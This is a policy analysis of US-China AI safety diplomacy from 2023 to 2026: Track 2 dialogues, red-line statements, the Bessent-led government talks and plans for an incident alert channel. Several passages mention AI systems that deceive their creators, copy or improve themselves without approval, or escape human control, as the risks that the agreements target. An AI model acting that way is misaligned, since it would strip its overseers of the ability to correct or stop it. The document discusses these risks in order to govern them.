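It is hard to discuss AI safety without revealing something about how to build better AI. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make the models behave well, but the same method also makes them more useful. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that a dialogue could pass such knowledge to a rival, and that participants might reveal how capable their country's AI systems are or where they are weak. A participant who mentioned that the AI in critical infrastructure failed easily would help an attacker choose a target.

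It is unclear whether such disclosures would speed up an AI race. In one mathematical model, a race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's capabilities. In a later model, this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning.

Guest and Williams recommended topics that people can discuss without technical secrets, such as how companies assess a model before release, what each country has learned from regulating AI, and which systems nobody should build. They thought some technical subjects were also fairly safe, including how to notice when a system behaves unusually. Their advice covers only the agenda, not the risk of spies targeting the people attending.

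Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have argued that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were defending government talks. Their argument applies at least as well to unofficial ones, though it may not reassure Beijing.

A dialogue can backfire even if nobody leaks anything. Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen warnings about catastrophic AI risks make people keener for their own side to build powerful AI. They advised organisers to spend little time on military uses of AI, because people tend to think of national security as a contest.

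### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Heide's organisation, the Safe AI Forum, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together mostly academic scientists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio started the series with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhang is a former president of Baidu, a Chinese internet company.

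A group of AI scientists from China and the West first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains their statement in English and Chinese. The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register the most capable models, require independent audits and order the shutdown of any system that crossed a "red line", a limit no AI system should pass. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. But they did not specify the red lines, and none of the 19 signatories listed a leading American AI company as an affiliation.

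The scientists agreed on the red lines at their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its power unduly, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Other red lines ruled out systems that deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who joined the series at this meeting, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.

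In Venice that September, they worked out how to check whether a developer was respecting the red lines. Gardels reproduces the plan in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would test each model against early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest it might be approaching a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. A government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, because AI systems that interact with one another may behave in ways that testing did not predict.

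The Venice group also wanted an international body of national safety authorities, and independent funds for research on how to verify claims made by developers and states. The Venice statement offers negotiators the most of the five IDAIS statements because it describes a procedure they could adopt or amend. Gardels, whose institute hosted the meeting, called it the first East-West scientific consensus on regulating AI as a global public good. The IDAIS series had described AI safety as a "global public good" a year earlier.

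The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on systems that deceive people or escape their control, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The signatories called again for red lines, and for research into systems that are safe by design. The meeting took place alongside China's main annual AI conference, and Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials during the visit, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China.

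The latest meeting, in London in 2026, turned from loss of control to deliberate misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), its main warning was that within a year, non-state actors with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. The scientists thought biological misuse would soon follow. They asked governments to coordinate prevention, starting with better protection for critical infrastructure and stronger safeguards on frontier models. Focusing on non-state attackers probably made the text easier to sign, because nobody had to discuss what the United States and China might do to each other.

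### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy hold a dialogue on the military questions that Guest and colleagues advised scientists to avoid. Brookings proposed it to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, after a July 2019 conference in Beijing, and the teams first met that October. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, when several members explained their methods in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been a senior Pentagon official under President Biden.

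The teams published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years. Chris Meserole, one of its founders, thought that among the most useful exercises was an early exchange of memos in which each side described how it thought AI systems could fail. If each country believes that the other doesn't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems, both have a reason to cut corners on safety. The memos gave the participants evidence against that belief. Meserole now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

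The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without revealing whose weapon it was. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to stop the accident from turning into a war. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and each team's choices showed what it feared most.

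Their best-known product is a glossary they published in August 2024. The first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The teams set each government's existing definitions side by side rather than trying to agree on common ones. This can keep a diplomat from assuming that governments agree because they use the same phrase. Both sides might endorse "meaningful human control", for example, but understand it differently. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, said in the webinar that the point was to learn why the definitions differed, China Daily reported.

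The teams also disagreed about whether AI would soon, or ever, match people at most mental tasks. Chinese participants were more doubtful, which matters because a government that doesn't expect such systems has little reason to negotiate over them. Dong attributed the doubt partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition that treats intelligence as endless learning from experience, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical products.

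Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said the experts had come to trust one another but political tension had limited their progress. New sanctions made meetings harder to arrange. Members of both teams have still published together on military AI, as in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

### Public appeals

Some AI experts have turned from private meetings to public appeals, which can put more pressure on politicians.

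In September 2025 more than 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted an international agreement on what AI must never do, such as copy itself or impersonate a human, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that the signatories set the end of 2026 as the deadline and that several had worked for companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Baidu. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* notes that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba also signed.

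Within days, the United States responded indirectly by telling the UN Security Council that it opposed international bodies governing AI. By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement.

In July 2026 more than 200 Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and others spent three days at the papal summer residence outside Rome. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sent AI experts. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, by Pugwash, which helped to organise the event, describes two days of panels and working groups. On the third day, the participants launched the Rome Declaration. At least one sentence of it, about "an equally dangerous AI race", had already appeared in the organisers' preparatory material.

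The full text of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) makes several requests specific enough for a government to accept or refuse. The participants wanted a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. The word "reckless" would cause trouble in a treaty, because a state could claim that its own use of AI was careful. The participants also asked nuclear-armed states to review their nuclear control systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit. They argued that no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement of AI unless people can monitor and stop it. They also called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development, which would depend on ways to check that everyone was slowing down.

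No such treaty talks have begun. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticises the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. People at the AI companies have gone further than their governments. Two weeks after the assembly, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling its pace. Clarke called their request vague.

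The Strategic Foresight Group argues that governments already agree on more than they realise. Its report, *The Essential Convergence*, proposes to build on this agreement with a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) summarises the report's argument that countries as different as China, Brazil and South Africa are adopting complementary approaches to the gravest risks. Thomas Greminger, the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says a light framework could therefore give them shared definitions, minimum safeguards and a way to respond together in an emergency.

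China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and the EU and India have issued guidance, according to an article on the GCSP website. Supporters cite these measures, but they are weak evidence that any of these governments would accept common obligations, because each can still change its own rules.

The group launched the compact in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue on AI opened there. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes the launch as a search for lessons from the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group unveils AI report* says the audience included leaders of the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Heads of humanitarian and civil society organisations promised support, according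 to ICT4Peace, but neither they nor the leaders in the audience can sign on behalf of a state.

Many governments had priorities other than safety. In the consultations before the UN meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

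### Did any government use the ideas?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with laying the groundwork over five years, which is the strongest claim of influence. Kahl more cautiously called human control an area of agreement that had emerged in the dialogue, and was proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped fund the dialogue, traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

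The dates support Kahl's version better than Forrest's. In the spring of 2024, about seven months before the presidents' statement, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams agreed that humans must make the final decision. So the experts had agreed before the presidents did. But the glossary came out only three months before the statement, when the governments had already been negotiating for most of a year.

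The American government was interested in the subject independently of Brookings. In November 2023, an expert told Breaking Defense, for *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, that the White House was already interested in discussing limits on AI in nuclear command with China. Another expert thought that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to such limits. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand nuclear command to anyone or anything else.

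Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, disputes that the statement was easy to get. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that it took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would require China to break with its partner. The principle may still have been easy to accept, even though the joint statement was hard to obtain. Sullivan also calls Track 2 work valuable but doesn't connect it to the statement. The dialogue may have helped by showing officials that Chinese experts would accept the principle, but without a negotiator's testimony or the governments' records, the organisers' claim that it contributed is unconfirmed.

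The influence of IDAIS is even harder to isolate. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul named some of the same dangers, including models that evade human oversight. But companies such as Anthropic had already begun to put similar limits in their safety policies, and China did not sign the ministers' statement. Several governments agreed to link their testing institutes four months before the Venice group asked for a body to connect national safety authorities. Hinton's meetings in Shanghai show that he had access to officials, but not what they did with his advice. Chinese leaders also have their own advisers. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the same Shanghai conference that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape control.

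### Who is in the room

Critics complain that the same people attend every time. All four founders of IDAIS took part in its fifth meeting, and Yao signed each of the first three statements, according to the signatories' biographies in FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Guest and colleagues see a trade-off between widening the network with newcomers and building stronger relationships among regular participants. The Tsinghua centre tries to do both by consulting a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, many of whom don't attend every round. Repetition is a bigger weakness for public statements, because a fifth statement from much the same group is little evidence that concern among scientists has spread.

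Participants also have no mandate. Some officials resent people who appear to conduct foreign policy without permission, which is one reason organisers stress that everyone speaks only for themselves. R. David Edelman, a former American official in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, finds this lack of a mandate useful because it gives governments "total deniability". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he adds that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" and rely on outsiders to explore ideas for them. This is a good defence of Track 2 as preparation, but preparation doesn't help much if no official is waiting for the results. Sullivan insists that nothing can replace direct talks between governments.

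The hardest objection to answer is that Chinese participants are less free than Americans to disagree with their government. Guest and colleagues expected them to have closer official ties on average, and warned that these ties might limit what they could say. The usual reply is that such ties make them better messengers, as with Soviet scientists at Pugwash. They also do not simply repeat official texts, since Chinese scientists signed the Beijing red lines shortly before their government declined to join the ministers in Seoul.

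In China, scientists can warn about AI without contradicting the government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements, includes a call for humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". When a Chinese scientist signs a warning about loss of control, foreign diplomats therefore learn more about what Beijing will tolerate than about whether Chinese scientists reached that view independently.

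## Government talks between the United States and China

Official talks between the United States and China on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed for two years and resumed in 2026. So far they have produced a principle about nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue and a plan for a warning line. The American account also includes an agreement on military decisions, but the Chinese account does not. Throughout, the two governments have struggled to agree on what the talks are for and who should attend.

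### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and the first round took place six months later. Two officials led the American delegation, one from the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff) and one from the State Department's office for emerging technology. China sent officials from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than the arms control department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

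The American and Chinese teams came to the talks with different priorities. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Singer concludes that the round made no meaningful progress.

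Asia Society gives almost the opposite account, saying that both sides relied on generalists and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". Both accounts could be true if American experts attended as advisers while the officials in charge had no authority over AI models and no staff who could test them. Asia Society also mainly blames the lack of expertise and authority for the channel not surviving the change of administration in 2025. That seems too strong, since a new president can drop a predecessor's dialogue even if many engineers take part in it.

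Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva talks with producing it. But Sullivan recalls more than a year of negotiation, which would mean that officials started before Geneva and that the talks there could at most have helped the deal along. In mid-2026 Asia Society still counted the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

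### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up a dialogue between the two governments. The US government issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

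One reason to try again was that the technology had become more alarming. Singer wrote on the eve of the summit that American models had begun to find security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. China had also put more work into safety. The Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought its results resembled his company's. American technical experts would now have Chinese counterparts to compare findings with.

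The two governments described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. This would burden Chinese companies most, because they release many of the best models that anyone can download. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. According to the newsletter, this suggested that China would discuss a wider range of safety issues.

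Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks. They took about 18.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

By July the administration had chosen Bessent to lead its delegation, Quartz reported. In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the proposed agenda, citing sources briefed on the plans. The Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI. They had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals.

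American officials also wanted to complain about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more capable one. A White House adviser had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model this way. The United States would therefore have accused Chinese companies of theft while asking them to share security information with American companies.

Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans that the AI talks mattered and saw them as a major result of the coming presidential summit, but they were less keen on limits. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China* that in mid-September the Chinese foreign ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". The Trump administration had flatly rejected the same calls, arguing that it was in a race with China. Bessent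 nevertheless told the two reporters that he was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models.

The meeting on 20 September, at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, was mainly about trade, although Chen's sources had expected talks devoted entirely to AI. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who runs trade negotiations with the United States. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) gives the two subjects roughly equal prominence. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in the headline but covers it in only one sentence, at the end.

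One of Chen's sources had thought that the countries' top science officials, Michael Kratsios and Yin Hejun, might attend, but neither appears in Xinhua's report. They had already met at the start of the month, at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. There China signed the Carolina Principles, an agreement that discourages governments from writing AI-specific regulations. The United States and China have rarely agreed on AI policy in writing.

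Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
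| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the New York meeting as the first. The most awkward difference between the texts is the name. Berkowitz reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who knew only that meaning might wonder whether a chatbot's mistake could count as an "SI incident". The two governments could prevent this confusion by agreeing on a definition in advance.

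*China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Xinhua, 2026) lists AI as one of the eight outcomes. Outside those eight, the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The two governments were therefore handling military crises and AI incidents separately, although the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship that spring had involved both.

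In the days after the summit, China called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw value in the emphasis on working-level contacts. He told the Associated Press that this emphasis suggested an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on two leaders getting along (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

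### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of what the dialogue would do. He said the two sides would tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the speech, adds that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

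Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. On its face, this would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to the rest of warfare.

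The agreement's scope depends on which half of Bessent's statement counts. The first half covers every military decision, and the second only major actions. A ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi had affirmed for nuclear weapons, since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it is still involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

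The Chinese account does not mention such an agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control, but he does not refer to military decisions. The only agreement the account reports is to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship in general.

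Bessent's account may still be right. Xi's remark is consistent with it, and leaders sometimes agree in private on things their officials have not yet written down. But it is hard to hold a government to an agreement it has never published. In May the roles were reversed, and Beijing announced a dialogue that Washington had not put in an official statement.

Both governments had also promised to hold a round of the AI dialogue in November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention one, so it is unclear whether that round took place.

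### What follows from the Treasury's lead

Bessent got the job because he was already negotiating with China. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks that Trump had asked him to lead, and a senior official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China". He has the advantages of being close to the president and trusted by companies, and he helped calm the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. A dialogue attached to trade talks also meets regularly, because trade officials have to meet anyway.

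The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. Bessent's role also influences whom China sends. He Lifeng is his counterpart under diplomatic protocol, but He's main responsibilities are finance, commerce and trade. Another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, coordinates technology policy, and one of Chen's sources said that Beijing might consider him instead. Two economic officials are currently leading talks that may have to cover biological weapons and, if Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, military command.

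The State Department's arms control bureau would be better suited to the military questions. Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would suit the testing and release of commercial models, because too much money is at stake. The two governments may therefore do better to run separate military and technical groups under the same dialogue than to seek a single lead agency.

A technical group would need people who test models. On the American side, most of them work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI test their models under voluntary arrangements, but it cannot stop them from releasing a model. CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials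 reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results.

The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and laboratories are a second group of testers. Since April 2024 they have checked, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone obtain nuclear or radiological weapons.

China has no equivalent of CAISI. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutes. The network does not test models itself, but several members do, including the Shanghai AI Lab. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation in the talks awkward. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs a government-backed safety institute in Beijing, joins the Chinese team.

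Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who understand model testing have little power over decisions, which are made by people who do not understand it. Sending better experts would solve only half of the problem, because they would also need instructions from someone senior enough to act on what they learn.

### How much should the talks cover?

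Singer wants a narrow conversation about how to test models for extreme risks. He compares these tests to crash tests for cars, though he notes that AI tests are immature and mostly not standardised, and that models keep changing after release. The two sides could discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. The US government should work closely with AI developers to decide what is safe to say, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

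Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, also thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic. The steps she suggests include technical exchanges on testing and exercises in which the two sides work through imagined AI emergencies, together or in parallel.

Even a modest exchange can cause suspicion. Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it, and in Washington this sounds like a request for American technology. The exchange would also leave companies free to release any model they liked. Its main benefit would be regular contact between the two countries' testers, who do not have it now. Asia Society notes that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

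Other Chinese experts want more from the talks. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and by agreeing on detailed limits for AI in nuclear command systems. He considers a total ban there unrealistic. He would also discuss deepfakes, employment and climate change. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the talks to keep to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control, with the two countries on equal terms. The newsletter quotes her warning that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

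Cai's condition is reasonable and should be easy to meet in talks about testing, since each side can describe its own methods. Sun's agenda is harder to carry out, because every added subject brings in more ministries, and neither government has worked out how to coordinate the ones it already needs. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse and reaching loss of control only in the most optimistic case.

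Cybersecurity was also first on the American list in September, but it may be the wrong topic to start with. American officials believe Chinese hackers have targeted American critical infrastructure, so neither side will want to explain how its models attack or defend networks. Asia Society thinks AI's potential to help people build weapons of mass destruction may be easier to discuss. Neither government wants third parties to learn how to build such weapons, and both have mentioned the danger in official documents.

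### Chips for safety

Under the most ambitious proposal, the United States would relax its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Singer rejects this "chips for safety" deal and notes that it was also rejected in 2024. He spends little time on the reasons, and the idea has some merit. The Chinese delegation wanted chips in Geneva, and a government is more likely to accept burdensome limits if it gets something in return.

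The case against trading chips for a safety promise is stronger. The United States could not take back chips it had delivered, while China could quietly abandon a promise that nobody knew how to check. The chips would also help Chinese companies train more powerful models, which the promise would cover. And China has its own reasons to prevent a disaster, so it should not need chips in return for measures that protect it. This last argument is weaker for risks that worry Washington more than Beijing.

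On 16 November, however, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on the advanced AI chips that China can use. AsiaOne reports that the new restrictions also cover chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said afterwards that this remote access had been curtailed.

Xi called for more coordination on AI safety when he met Trump, despite the restrictions. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

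His separation of the two subjects will be hard to maintain, because the same people handle both. Bessent negotiates with the same vice-premier on AI and trade. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so Chinese experts who came to compare tests with it would be meeting employees of the department that restricts China's access to chips. Bessent had also publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over those restrictions, though he played down the disagreement after Shenzhen.

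A negotiator could trade away the new restrictions later, but Bessent has shown no sign of wanting to. Access to American chips may also be losing its value as an inducement. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced American chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

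Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which could leave little time for AI. If they discuss AI again, a joint text on military decisions would show whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

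## Warning channels for AI incidents

An incident channel is a standing line that one government uses to warn another of a serious AI incident. Washington and Beijing agreed on one in September 2026, and Berkowitz notes that some people have likened it to the Cold War's "red telephone". The comparison leaves out the hardest part, which is getting the news to the officials who would use the line. A president can quickly find out whether his own country has launched a missile, but the first person to notice trouble with AI will probably be an engineer at a private company, and the news has to pass through several offices to reach those officials.

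### What Washington and Beijing have settled

A company first has to detect the incident and work out that its own model caused it. It then tells its government, where officials judge whether the incident is serious enough to matter abroad. If they decide it is, they alert the other government, which has to reply and act on the warning, for example by disconnecting a threatened system.

At the New York meeting on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented the proposal as a way to communicate rather than anything resembling a treaty. This probably made it easier for the two presidents to agree within a week, but it also meant that nobody had to write any rules first.

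The rules were still missing in mid-November (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The table compares what the two governments have said publicly with what they would need to decide.

| Step | What is public | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects an incident | Nothing | Which incidents developers should look for |
| The company tells its government | The US wanted companies in both countries to share information about threats | Which office receives the report, and how soon |
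| Officials judge its seriousness | Bessent has spoken of "national security" events and of "serious" incidents | The threshold, and who applies it |
| One government alerts the other | Both governments agreed to set up a channel, and Bessent expects swift notice | Staffing, deadlines and what an alert must contain |
| The receiver replies and acts | Nothing | Any duty to acknowledge, answer or help |

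Bessent's description also leaves unclear which government would give notice of some incidents. He spoke of each government giving notice of a serious incident involving its own models. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it against an American hospital. Washington would know about the attack first, and Beijing might know nothing about it.

The two governments have moved faster on trade. Their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November and already has a working group on farm goods, according to Ng. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises a speech in which Bessent described both the board and the AI dialogue. The trade plans included tonnages of soybeans and coal.

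In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for giving notice, or a common idea of how to respond, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. Older warning systems have dealt with this problem in different ways.

### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. The hotline, as it became known, was a teleprinter rather than a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave leaders time to think and avoided mistakes by interpreters working under pressure.

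The memorandum required each government to keep its end of the line working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. It did not specify which events called for a message or oblige anyone to reply. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet vessels in the area might otherwise have misread the flight. Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and why, but a government may not know this about an AI agent.

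In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, with staff on duty day and night. The centers send each other routine notices in fixed formats. Before launching a long-range ballistic missile, for example, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the expected landing area. The duty officer doesn't have to decide whether the launch is alarming, because the agreement requires a notice regardless. Either side may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill.

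Such routines can survive very bad relations. In November 2024 Russia fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow said its centre had automatically warned the Americans 30 minutes beforehand, and the Pentagon confirmed it had received brief notice.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the centres for notices about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but there is little evidence that it changed what Russia did.

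China has less of this history, and one episode is discouraging. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The equipment worked and China knew who was calling, but it treated answering as a favour it could withhold.

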